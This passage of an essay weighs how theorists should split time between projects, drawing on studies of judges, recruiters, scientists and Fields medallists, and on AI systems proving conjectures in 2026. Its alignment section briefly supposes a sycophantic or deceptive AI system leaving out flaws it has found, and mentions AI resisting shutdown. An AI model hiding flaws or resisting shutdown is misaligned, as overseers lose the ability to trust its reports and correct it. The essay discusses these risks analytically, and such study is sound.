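|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 2 hours | 6 hours 23 minutes |
| 4 hours | about 54 hours |

The model overstates the delay from interruptions, because people rarely forget everything. But it explains why a theorist can answer email all day in a noisy office and still make no progress on a proof. Even without silence, a theorist who can split the four-hour step into sixteen quarter-hour steps and write down the result of each would finish the whole argument in about four and a half hours instead of 54.

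A meeting is less harmful than a random interruption of the same length because the theorist knows when it will start, and can stop at a sensible point and note what to do next. But a one-hour meeting in the middle of a four-hour morning leaves two blocks of an hour and a half, while the same meeting at the end leaves one block of three hours. How much better the three-hour block is depends on how long the theorist can concentrate. Tao, Littlewood and the Berlin violinists all worked for roughly one to two hours at a time, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from protecting blocks of one and a half to two hours, and that an empty day is less important.

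A block of free time can also be wasted. Mark told Gallup that the people she observed caused about 44 percent of their interruptions themselves. She once closed her office door to work for three free hours on the paper about this study, but spent all three on small tasks that had built up.

### Two projects over several weeks

Suppose that switching takes no time, and that a theorist has two projects that each need ten days of work. If the theorist does one and then the other, they finish on days 10 and 20, or day 15 on average. If the theorist alternates daily, the first project gets the odd days and the second gets the even days, so they finish on days 19 and 20, or day 19.5 on average. Alternating delays the first project by nine days and doesn't finish the second any sooner.

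Alternating in five-day blocks is a compromise. The projects finish on days 15 and 20, and the theorist switches three times instead of nineteen.

The delay grows with the number of projects. Someone who does ten such projects one at a time finishes one every ten days. Someone who rotates among them daily finishes the first on day 91 and the last on day 100. On day 90, a manager or funder would see nine finished projects from the first person and none from the second.

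### The Italian judges

*The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use* (Ichino, Persico and Coviello, 2015) looked for this pattern among Italian judges. A lottery assigned the cases, so the judges received similar workloads, but some worked on many trials at once and others on only a few. Those who worked on more trials at once took longer to complete their caseloads. Parties did not appeal a larger share of their decisions, so there was no sign that working this way made the decisions worse.

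Slowness also causes juggling, so comparing fast and slow judges would not have been enough to show that juggling causes delay. A judge who receives ten cases a month and takes six months over each will have about 60 open, while one who takes twelve months will have about 120, whatever the reason for the delay. Ichino and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each judge's results at different times and by using the lottery, which changes the cases a judge receives for reasons unrelated to how fast that judge works. This makes the study much better evidence of cause and effect than most research on working habits.

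*Time Allocation and Task Juggling* (2014), by the same economists, models a worker who receives new projects over time and shows that working on too many at once lowers the rate at which the worker finishes them. A worker who keeps opening new projects spreads the same effort over more of them, and a growing share of that effort goes into projects that are still unfinished.

They also suggest why people work on several projects at once even when it slows them down. Each client or co-worker presses the worker to attend to their project first, so the worker gives everyone a little time. Theorists with several co-authors face similar pressure. If one co-author asks for progress every week, the theorist works on that paper and the others wait.

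Judges have far more cases than theorists have problems, and most cases end after a fairly predictable series of steps. The result for judges is a good reason not to work on twenty problems at once, but it is weaker evidence against starting a second.

### When projects have to wait

Alternating can save time if a theorist can't work on the same project every day. Suppose each of the two ten-day projects needs a day's pause after every day of work. The first project then takes until day 19, even if the theorist does nothing else. If the second starts on day 20, it ends on day 38. A theorist who instead works on each project during the other's pauses still finishes them on days 19 and 20.

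| | First project ends | Second project ends | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses needed, one after the other | day 10 | day 20 | 15 |
| No pauses needed, alternated daily | day 19 | day 20 | 19.5 |
| Pauses needed, one after the other | day 19 | day 38 | 28.5 |
| Pauses needed, alternated daily | day 19 | day 20 | 19.5 |

Alternating finishes the second project 18 days sooner without delaying the first. Losing a realistic amount of time at each switch would not change this much. If each of the nineteen switches took half an hour out of a four-hour research day, the theorist would lose about two and a half days in total and finish on day 23.

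More generally, if each day of work on a project requires *p* days of waiting, a researcher needs *p* + 1 open projects to have something to work on every day. If the wait is one day, two projects are enough, and a third would only delay the other two. If the wait is four days, the researcher needs five. So the best number of projects depends mostly on how much of a project's duration is spent waiting.

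Theorists sometimes have to wait, as when a co-author is checking a lemma or a referee has the paper. Whether their own thinking also needs pauses is much less certain, since the evidence for incubation comes mainly from short puzzles. Pauses might also help without being necessary, by reducing the total work a project takes. Suppose two projects each take ten days when worked on every day. Done in turn, they finish on days 10 and 20, which averages to day 15. If alternating between them daily cut each to nine days of work, they would finish on days 17 and 18. The second would finish two days earlier, but the average would still be later. For the average to be earlier too, the pauses would have to save more than about a fifth of the work. A theorist who needs one result soon should therefore stay with one project unless it has to wait.

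### Recruiters and pump engineers

Studies of firms have found that performance first rises and then falls as the number of projects grows, as this reasoning predicts. *Information, Technology and Information Worker Productivity* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Van Alstyne, 2011) studied an executive search firm whose recruiters earn revenue by filling posts, not by the hour. The firm's accounts recorded the start and end dates of more than 1,300 searches over five years. Recruiters who ran a few searches at once completed more of them and earned more revenue than those who ran fewer. Beyond some point, recruiters who ran more searches at once had lower completion rates and earned less revenue.

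Aral and colleagues attribute the rise to lulls in the work. A recruiter who is waiting for a candidate to return a call can work on another search. Once the lulls are filled, extra searches interfere with each other. The firm's chief information officer said that people who took on too many "can't tell one project from another."

The number of posts a recruiter fills per month is the number of open searches divided by the months each one takes. In a hypothetical example, a recruiter with four open searches that take four months each fills one post a month. With eight searches that take six months each, the recruiter fills 1.33 posts a month, although every client waits longer. With twelve searches that take twelve months each, the recruiter is back to one post a month, and clients wait three times as long as they did with four searches.

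The best number of simultaneous searches is hard to infer from such data. A firm probably gives more searches to its best recruiters, which makes multitasking look better than it is. But slow recruiters also accumulate open searches, as slow judges accumulate open cases, and this makes multitasking look worse than it is.

Anatoli Colicev, Tuuli Hakkarainen and Torben Pedersen found a similar curve in product development. *Three tips to get better results when allocating people to multiple projects* (Todesco, 2022) reports that they tracked 580 employees and 42 projects at one multinational company, month by month. According to Colicev and Hakkarainen, in *How many work projects are too many?*, the company makes hydraulic pumps and the best number was about five projects at once. People with fewer projects lost time waiting for colleagues to deliver their parts, while those with more had trouble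 concentrating on any of them.

The figure of five projects is not a good guide for theorists, because the researchers measured performance by how closely projects met their deadlines, and theoretical problems seldom have meaningful deadlines. The pump company's employees also worked in teams, where one person's delay leaves another idle. A theorist who works alone has fewer such lulls, and so less room for extra projects, unless time spent stuck on a problem counts as a lull. Surveys of scientists' own projects are more relevant to how many a theorist should take on.

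The pump study also found that people coped better with several projects when they had specialised knowledge, already knew their colleagues and worked on similar projects. The first two probably help theorists too, since they can return to a familiar field or co-author without much preparation. Working on similar problems is riskier. It makes switching easier, but the problems may depend on the same missing idea, and then work on both will stall at the same time.

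## Do researchers with several projects produce more?

Scientists with several projects publish more, on average, than scientists with only one. This is weak evidence that taking on a second project would increase output, because productive people accumulate projects anyway. Studies of how often scientists change topic measure a different habit, though people often cite them in support of working on several projects at once. A mathematician can keep five problems open in one field for thirty years, or move to a new field every few years while working on one problem at a time.

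### Surveys of academic scientists

Mary Frank Fox and Sushanta Mohapatra (2007) reported that university scientists who worked on one project at a time had fewer publications than those who worked on more than one. Flourish (2009), a newsletter for scholarly writers, concluded from this that "The more you do, the more you produce" in advice to students worried about taking on too much.

That conclusion goes well beyond the finding. Comparing people who had one project with everyone else can't show that six projects are better than two, and the recruiters and pump engineers did worse once they had more than a certain number of projects. The comparison also doesn't explain why the people with one project published less. Some may have been new to the job or busy with teaching, and others may have picked a very hard problem.

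A survey will tend to find that researchers who publish more have more projects in progress, even if the extra projects did nothing to make them productive. If every paper takes two years, someone who finishes one every two years has one in progress on average, and someone who finishes three a year has six.

A survey in 2003 and 2004 covered 607 professors of science, engineering and computing at eight American research universities. About 16 percent of them had at least 20 articles published or accepted in the previous three years, and this group accounted for 44 percent of all the articles. If each article took two years, a professor with 20 would have about 13 in progress at any time, or about seven if each took one year.

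The same survey suggests that seniority and collaboration help researchers take on many projects. Full professors had more than 25 times the odds of assistant professors of being in the prolific group, even though the count covered only three recent years and so excluded their earlier work. Each kind of collaboration that respondents reported (within their department, elsewhere in the university or at other institutions) raised the odds by about 70 percent. Talking about research with departmental colleagues every day or week made no detectable difference.

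A full professor usually has students and grants, and each student needs a project. Well-known scientists also get more invitations to collaborate. Success therefore leads to more projects, and so to more papers with the professor's name on them, even if the professor's own hours produce no more than before. Conversely, having several projects may help a scientist become a full professor. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

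Ichino and colleagues could separate them for Italian judges because a lottery assigned the cases, but scientists are not assigned research projects by lottery. The survey of prolific professors is also a poor guide to theorists, since it included only about 21 mathematicians, who published fewer papers than the engineers.

### Forty scientists

Popular accounts of creative people with many projects are often based on a study of 40 male scientists, whom the psychologist Bernice Eiduson began interviewing in 1958. In *Scientists and Their Psychological World*, she describes them as staff of universities and research institutions on the American West Coast, on average fifteen years past their doctorates. Sixteen were in biology and zoology, twelve in chemistry, six in physics, six in earth and soil sciences, and none in mathematics.

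Eiduson deliberately did not choose the men for their success, which makes the study more useful than most collections of stories about geniuses. Four of them won Nobel prizes, including the physicist Richard Feynman and the chemist Linus Pauling, but later researchers could compare them with less successful men in the same study.

Robert Root-Bernstein, Maurine Bernstein and Helen Garnier compared more and less successful scientists in a 1995 paper. According to a2ru's *Top Scientific Work Correlated with Serious Arts and Crafts Engagement* (2013), they found that the successful scientists had "highly integrated networks of enterprise". A network of enterprise is the set of projects and interests that a person pursues over many years. The less successful men had fewer activities outside science and did not connect them with their work. Success also correlated with visual thinking and with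 artistic and musical hobbies.

This supports pursuing several activities at once, but a network of enterprise can include painting or playing the piano as well as a second research problem. The difference also depended partly on how well the activities fitted together, so working on three unrelated problems might not have the same benefit.

Forty people is a small sample for a study of so many habits. In a group that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. About one in twenty comparisons between unrelated things will pass that test by chance, so the more habits the researchers looked at, the more chance results they should expect.

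The best-known figure from this research comes from a talk by the writer Tim Harford, *A powerful way to unleash your natural creativity*, which GoTranscript published as *The Power of Slow-Motion Multitasking*. He says that the most enduringly creative of the scientists switched topics an average of 43 times in their first 100 papers. A scientist with only two topics could switch about that often. If 70 papers were on one topic and 30 on the other, in random order, the chance that a paper's topic differed from the previous one's would be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent, which gives about 42 switches in 100 papers. A scientist who worked through ten topics one after the other would switch only nine times.

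So a high count of switches is a sign that someone kept returning to the same few topics, and probably had them in progress over the same years. To know whether this helped, we would also need the count for the less successful men, preferably over the same number of papers.

### Several topics at once

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, counted topic switches for a much larger group, 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each in the journals of the American Physical Society. They linked any two papers by the same physicist that shared a reference, used an algorithm to sort the papers into clusters, and treated each cluster of three or more papers as a topic. Physicists typically had about four topics in a career, and for half of them the three largest topics covered more than 70 percent of their papers.

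The main measure is the chance that a physicist's next paper is on a different topic from the last. This chance rose until about the twentieth year of a career. The most productive tenth of physicists switched topics less than average for roughly their first twelve years and more than average after that. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage.

A lack of results could be causing the switching in the early pattern. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a young physicist may switch often because the area is dull or too difficult to make progress in. The later pattern may again reflect students, because a professor whose four students work on four topics will publish on all of them. The researchers got similar results after excluding papers for which a physicist deserved little credit, but a formula for sharing credit may still assign plenty to the head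 of a group.

They suggest that people who switch a lot get fewer citations per paper because they are less likely to look like leaders in any one field. This is plausible, and it means that their papers aren't necessarily worse.

Zeng and colleagues advise funders to encourage young scientists to concentrate on their current topics, for example with follow-up grants. Their correlations are weak support for this advice, because young physicists may be leaving unproductive topics, in which case a grant that keeps them on those topics would make things worse.

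They also built a simple model of how a physicist chooses what to work on next. In the version that fits the data best, the physicist goes back to a random earlier paper about 60 percent of the time, rather than continuing from the latest one, and about 20 percent of the time jumps to something less closely related. This version produces about the right number of topics per career and per year, with the yearly number peaking at 1.8. Much of the switching in real careers is therefore probably people returning to something they already know.

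This makes the study more relevant to parallel projects than its title suggests. But it can't detect switching between two problems within the same topic, which is probably the most common arrangement for a theorist, so someone who works this way would appear not to switch at all.

### Leaving a field

Moving permanently to a new field is different from working on several projects at once, and studies of it seem to disagree. *The impact of switching research fields* (Berkowitz, 2021) describes an analysis by Tao Jia and colleagues of more than 14,000 physicists. They used the field codes assigned by journals to compare the topics of each physicist's first papers with those of the same number of last papers. The more a physicist's topics had changed, the more the citations of the later papers exceeded those of the earlier ones. The change in topics was not significantly related to the number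 of papers published each year.

This result and that of Zeng and colleagues can both be true, although they seem opposed. A physicist who spends ten years on plasmas and then ten on molecular biology has moved a long way but switched only once. Jia's team also compared people with their own earlier selves, while Zeng's compared different people. Jia's method removes fixed differences in talent, but it leaves out physicists who moved, failed and stopped publishing. Zeng raised another doubt when Berkowitz asked him about the work. Some scientists may have an exciting idea in another field before they move, in which case the benefit would come from the idea, and moving without one would not help.

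In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues measured the effect of changing topics on a much larger scale. For millions of papers, they compared the journals each paper cited with those its authors had cited before. The further a paper was from its authors' earlier work, the less likely it was to be among the most cited in its field. This "pivot penalty" appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared among scientists who moved into COVID-19 research during the pandemic. They had an outside reason to move, so they are less likely to have moved because they were already doing badly.

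A reviewer of an earlier version, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised its data but thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields and suggested that the timing of rewards could explain part of the penalty. Timing might also reconcile this study with Jia's. An author's first paper in a new field may be weak because the author is still learning, while papers from ten years later may be very good but no longer count as pivots, because by then they are close to the author's recent work.

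### After the Fields Medal

The best evidence about mathematicians comes from a study of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared 47 medalists with 43 "contenders" who had won other major prizes and whose early work was highly cited. Mathematicians can win the medal only up to about the age of 40, and the prize committee meets only every four years. A birthday a few weeks too early can rule someone out, so luck partly determined who won.

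Up to age 39, the medallists and the contenders both published about 3.4 papers a year. After 40, the medallists published 1.2 fewer a year than the contenders. When Borjas and Doran allowed for age, calendar year and lasting differences between individuals, they estimated the drop after the medal at about 20 to 24 percent. The medallists' papers also drew fewer citations each.

Two of the prizes used to find contenders, the Abel and the Wolf, usually come late in life, so some contenders may have won them because they stayed productive. This would exaggerate the medallists' decline, but the results were similar when Borjas and Doran left out everyone who had won either prize.

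Borjas and Doran also measured how often medallists and contenders worked in unfamiliar fields. The data divide mathematics into 73 fields. Borjas and Doran took each person's two most common fields before the medal, plus the 15 fields closest to each, and counted any paper outside these as unfamiliar. Such papers made up about 5 percent of both groups' output before the medal. Afterwards the share rose to 10 percent for contenders and 25 percent for medallists.

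A paper in unfamiliar territory came after a gap about 0.2 years longer than other papers did. Borjas and Doran used this to estimate how much of the decline was due to moving:

1. The medal raised the share of papers in unfamiliar fields by about 15 percentage points.
2. At four papers a year, this is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 extra papers of this kind.
3. Each takes 0.2 years longer, so together they use up 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years of every year.
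4. Losing 12 percent of the year accounts for about half of a 24 percent fall in output.

The estimate is rough, especially because mathematicians often write several papers at once, so the gap between two papers is not the time either one took. The other half of the decline could come from more leisure, or from the invitations and committees that follow a famous prize.

The drop in papers also doesn't fully measure how the medallists' work changed. After winning the Fields Medal, Stephen Smale began studying oscillators, such as pendulums and electrical circuits. This work helped lay the mathematical foundations of chaos theory, though a young physicist who asked him about it at the time thought it an absurd subject for a mathematician of his standing. David Mumford moved to the mathematics of vision, and René Thom developed catastrophe theory. Borjas and Doran point out that medallists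 could take such risks because their reputations were safe.

Borjas and Doran estimate that about half of the medallists' drop in output came from moving to new fields. A theorist avoids that part of the drop by choosing a second problem in a field they already know.

### How mathematicians choose problems

Sociologists have studied how mathematicians choose their problems since at least C. S. Fisher's work in 1973. For *Research mathematicians' practices in selecting mathematical problems*, Misfeldt and Johansen (2015) interviewed pure mathematicians. The mathematicians weighed their own interest and ability against the likelihood of getting results, and also considered what their peers value and find interesting.

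Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was more cautious than his reputation for ignoring the odds and working on one enormous problem suggests. According to Math with Bad Drawings' *Three Rules for Tackling a World Famous Math Problem* (2017), he had loved the problem as a child but thought it "irresponsible" to work on it as a professional. When someone at a talk asked how to get started on another famous old problem, whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers, he advised against trying it.

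Wiles returned to Fermat's Last Theorem in 1986, after Ken Ribet had connected it with a central conjecture in Wiles's own field, so he didn't have to learn a distant subject, and even a partial result would have interested his colleagues. He worked in secret for peace and quiet. According to Simon Singh's book *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997), he had almost finished a large piece of other research and published it in small instalments so that people would think he was working as usual. It would have been hard to tell from his publication count in those years that he was devoted to one problem.

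Michael Atiyah, a Fields medallist, told young mathematicians that people vary widely in personality and working style and should follow their own instincts. He may be right, but we can still work out what the choice between one project and several depends on.

### One problem or two?

Suppose a theorist who works full-time on a problem has a 10 percent chance of solving it each year. The theorist could instead divide the time equally between two such problems. The numbers are invented, and the table is based on the assumption that solving one problem does not affect the chance of solving the other.

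| Arrangement | Yearly chance per problem | Chance of at least one success in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, full-time | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Two problems, half-time | 6% | 11.6% | 71% |
| Two problems, half-time | 5% | 9.75% | 64% |
| Two problems, half-time | 3% | 5.9% | 46% |

The yearly chance of solving at least one of two problems is 1 − (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the chance for each. With *q* at 6 percent, this is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6 percent. Working on one problem and splitting time between two are equally good when *q* is about 5.1 percent. If half the time gives exactly half the chance, splitting time slightly lowers the chance of at least one success, because the theorist will occasionally solve both problems in the same year.

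So the result depends on whether half-time work keeps more or less than half of the chance of success. It can keep more if part of a full-time week is wasted. Suppose a theorist with one problem spends one day in six waiting for a co-author or repeating attempts that can't work. A theorist with two problems can spend those days on the other problem. Half a week then contains 60 percent as much useful work as the full week did, which is the 6 percent case.

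Working on a problem half-time gives it less than half the useful time if returning to it takes effort. Suppose the theorist loses no time when working on only one problem, but needs a full day to get back into a problem after working on another. If the theorist switches between two problems twice a week, each gets two and a half days, but getting back in takes one of them. That leaves each problem one and a half useful days out of five, which gives the 3 percent case. If the theorist switched only once in a month of 20 working days, each problem would get 47.5 percent of the useful time it would get from full-time work, and the yearly chance of at least one success would be about 9.3 percent.

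Whether a second problem helps also depends on how fatigue works. If Graham is right that tiredness after a morning of hard work is specific to the task, a researcher can work on a second problem in an afternoon that would have been nearly worthless for the first. But if the day's limit covers all hard thinking, as Huh and Tao describe, any time spent on the second problem has to come from the first.

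Delay may matter less in mathematics than elsewhere. The AMS notes that people don't usually consider mathematical research time-sensitive, so delaying one result to work on another is often acceptable.

A second problem is also useful because nobody knows in advance which problems are solvable. Suppose that each of two problems has an even chance of being hopeless with present methods, and that a year of full-time work on a solvable problem has a 20 percent chance of solving it. Either problem then has a 10 percent chance of being solved in its first year of work. After three failed years on one problem, it is more likely to be hopeless, and the chance of solving it in the next year falls to 6.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the untouched problem.

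A theorist who spends six years on one of these problems has a 37 percent chance of solving it, while spending three years on each of two gives a 43 percent chance of solving at least one. Either way, the theorist works on one problem at a time, so this benefit doesn't require switching every day. But if the second problem is in a distant field that takes a year to learn, the chance falls to 38 percent, almost the same as staying with one problem.

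The two problems need not be equally hard. A young mathematician on a five-year contract who works full-time on the 10 percent problem has a 59 percent chance of ending with nothing. Suppose the mathematician instead spends half the time on easier problems, with an even chance of solving one each year, and half-time work on the hard problem gives a 6 percent chance a year. The chance of ending with nothing falls to about 2 percent, which may well save the mathematician's career. But the chance of solving the hard problem, the one that matters most, also falls, from 41 percent to 27 percent, or to 14 percent if half-time work gives only 3 percent a year.

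## What changes for a theorist when AI does part of the mathematics?

The chances in these examples assume that a person does all the work. By late 2026 a theorist could give a precisely stated problem to an AI system and sometimes get back a correct proof within days. AI has done much less to shorten the time people need to choose and state the problem and to understand the answer. Alignment theorists often lack a precise statement of their problem, so they can delegate less to AI than mathematicians can.

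### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In the late 2000s the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random data with far fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. Other researchers had shown that after *T* looks, the chance of a "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the data, of degree at most 2*T*. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies much, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

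*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Bit 4 has an influence of 0.25, compared with 0.02 for bits 1 and 2 and 0.01 for bit 3. If there is always an influential bit, an ordinary computer can read it, then read the most influential of the rest, and soon predict the quantum computer's answer. Aaronson and Ambainis turned a question about quantum computers into a statement about polynomials, and an AI system could later work on that statement directly.

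A team at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), led by David Turturean and Jim Halverson, ran its system on the conjecture in 2026. The system, which used copies of a non-public Anthropic model, produced a complete proof on the third day. The proof passed verification in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

PSI told Aaronson about the result several weeks before announcing it on 6 November. Two days after the announcement, he wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had not yet understood the proof and was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. By then four other researchers had understood it and written an exposition. It is unclear how many hours this took them, but they were unusually well prepared, having proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August.

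### VP ≠ VNP and other proofs

Leslie Valiant posed the VP versus VNP problem in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant stays fairly easy to calculate as the table grows, but Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial.

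Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced roughly 73,000 lines of Lean. No mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic posted it. Faisal doesn't say how long the model ran.

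The next day Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, outlined the method in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Claude's proof splits the problem into two cases and settles one of them by diagonalisation, an old technique that Fortnow had surveyed in 2000. Aaronson also described the general approach that day in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), but made clear that he understood little of it so far.

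People understood another result faster. In a paper dated 25 October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logical puzzles. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that by 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity rather than the strongest result.

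OpenAI's 6 October paper on the unique games conjecture was much harder to read. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had been working towards a proof for many years, called it impossible to read without AI help in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She had to ask OpenAI's model Astra to piece together one of the main claims from statements scattered through the text.

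Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song describe a similar division of labour in their paper on finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. They write that AI generated the main ideas entirely, with little intellectual input from them. They then checked the argument carefully and simplified it. According to Aaronson, Moshkovitz had spent about two years on the same problem.

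These cases don't give a reliable average for human reading time, because nobody logged the hours and the best-known results attract the most eager readers. In every case, people had stated the problem years or decades before an AI system solved it.

### Checking and understanding

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). If a specialist needed 40 hours to read each manuscript properly (an invented figure), reading them all would take about 29,000 hours. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at roughly 8,000. If they shared the reading equally, each would spend less than four hours on it. But only a few people can read any particular manuscript, and several manuscripts may need the same readers.

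Lean removes most of the work of looking for errors. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the formal proof has 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second would take about 4,700 hours, but nobody needs to read it to know that the theorem is true.

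People still have to check that the formal statement says what they intend. Bill Gasarch points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that Lean might verify a different theorem from the intended one. In OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, for example, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. That difference is harmless, but a theorist who formalises "the AI system will not resist shutdown" could make a serious mistake of the same kind.

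Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours working through a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When he began presenting the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. Fortnow had none, and only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

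A theorist who only wants to use a result can rely on Lean to check the proof, but one who wants to extend the method or apply it to a slightly different problem usually has to know why it works. Lehalle (2026) argues in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that once correct proofs are plentiful, the scarce resource is a community's shared understanding of why a result matters and how to extend it.

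### When delegation saves time

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI systems can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. Whether delegating a task saves a theorist time also depends on how often the system succeeds and how long the theorist spends explaining the task and checking the result.

Suppose a task would take a theorist three hours and an AI system succeeds half the time. If it fails, the theorist does the whole task. Delegating saves an average of 90 minutes (0.5 × 3 hours), minus the time spent explaining and checking. If explaining and checking take two hours, the theorist would do better to work alone. If the system succeeded only a quarter of the time, even one hour of explaining and checking would be too much. When Lean can do the checking, delegation is worthwhile even at low success rates.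 OpenAI's mathematics system solved fewer than a tenth of the problems OpenAI gave it, and the release still transformed several fields.

This calculation assumes the theorist can tell whether the system succeeded. That can be difficult, because the system can complete every technical step and still not answer the question well.

### The theorist's day

The blogger dynomight estimates that AI makes them about 50 percent more productive at mathematics, even though it often does in minutes what would have taken them hours. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) explains that the gain is not larger because mathematics also includes thinking of theorems, organising results and understanding them. A gain of 50 percent means that the same work takes two-thirds of the time. If AI speeds up part of the work tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged, that part must originally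 have taken 37 percent of the time. Doing it instantly would raise the gain only to 59 percent. The 50 percent figure is one person's guess, and people often misjudge even how many hours they work.

The gain could be smaller still if a theorist has only about four good hours a day. Suppose a theorem needs eight hours of hard thinking and six of routine calculation and writing. The theorist thinks hard in the mornings and does the routine work in the afternoons, so the theorem takes two days. Delegating the routine work frees both afternoons but doesn't produce the theorem any sooner. If checking the AI system's calculations takes two hours of hard thinking, the theorem takes half a day longer than before. To produce theorems faster, the theorist has to delegate some of the hard thinking too, as PSI did.

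Checking an AI's mathematics can take hard thinking. The mathematician Najib Idrissi gives promising arguments to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong, and then reads the arguments critically himself. He explains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that he doesn't count the models' agreement as independent confirmation, because they tend to make the same mistakes. He has found that AI can surround a single error with a lot of sensible mathematics, so finding the error takes expertise.

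AI also gives theorists a new reason to keep several projects open, because they have to wait while a system works. Suppose each request takes an hour to run, and the theorist needs twenty minutes to read the result and write the next request. Four sessions would then fill the day, and a fifth would only leave results unread for longer. But the theorist would be moving to a different problem every twenty minutes, and would lose time and focus with each switch. If each request ran for three days instead, the theorist could concentrate on one problem for much longer.

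Nobody appears to have measured whether AI lengthens or breaks up a theorist's day. Idrissi has gone back to years of notes on ideas he had saved, so he at least seems to have more projects open. In *Mathematicians* (2026), the Fields medallist Michael Freedman writes that AI has made mathematicians study harder than they have since school. He advises them to leave loose ends to AI and work on the hardest problems. This is risky for someone who needs a job, and Freedman recognises part of the risk. He recalls the cryptographer Adi Shamir telling him that he had given up on P versus NP because he could find no test to distinguish working on it from doing nothing.

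A theorist who devotes years to a famous problem now also faces more competition. In the earlier example, someone with a 10 percent chance of solving a problem each year had a 65 percent chance of solving it within ten years. If other people's AI systems also have a 30 percent chance of solving it each year, the theorist's chance of getting there first falls to about 27 percent, even if ties count in the theorist's favour. Some researchers had organised their whole programmes around the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In alignment, it matters less who finds the proof, so being beaten to it would mainly hurt the theorist's career.

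Programmers who use AI also have to review its work, but their experience applies only partly to theory. Lean can make checking a proof easier than reviewing code. A bad definition is harder to catch than bad code because it causes no crashes or customer complaints, so other theorists may build on it for years.

### Finding the right definition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research into work that people can check by experiment, work they can check by formal methods such as proof, and "conceptual research", where neither helps much and people have to judge the arguments themselves. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

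A single piece of alignment theory often involves both proving theorems and judging whether the assumptions and definitions are right. Lean could check that Thornley's conclusion about the shutdown button follows from his six assumptions, but not whether a sensible agent has to satisfy the sixth, which was Thorstad's question. An AI system might prove a theorem about any definition of "explanation" that ARC proposes, but the definition also has to distinguish a safe diamond from a tampered camera in cases nobody has thought of yet.

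Braverman argues that as proofs become easy to produce, deciding which questions are worth asking becomes a central part of mathematicians' work. He sees this as a decision about what people value, which no machine can make for them. Alignment theorists have less freedom in choosing their questions, because they can all agree that a definition is interesting and still be wrong about whether it would prevent a disaster.

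AI can already help with part of this. A theorist could ask a system for twenty definitions and then for a counterexample to each. In the toy version of the diamond problem, the system might find that a thief could hack both cameras, and the theorist could confirm this in a minute. But as one of Carlsmith's critics pointed out, the theorist can verify a flaw the system finds but can't be sure there are no flaws when it finds none. A sycophantic or deceptive system could leave out flaws it had found.

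Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without first making major conceptual advances that they can't test by experiment. If he is right, the hardest conceptual work could wait until such systems exist. The critic doubts that training on checkable results will make AI good at noticing missing concepts. People would still have to judge the systems' work, and Carlsmith thinks people have a worse record of judging work in philosophy and futurism than in sciences such as biology.

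The most specific forecast comes from March 2026. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts alignment work into four categories:

| Type of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
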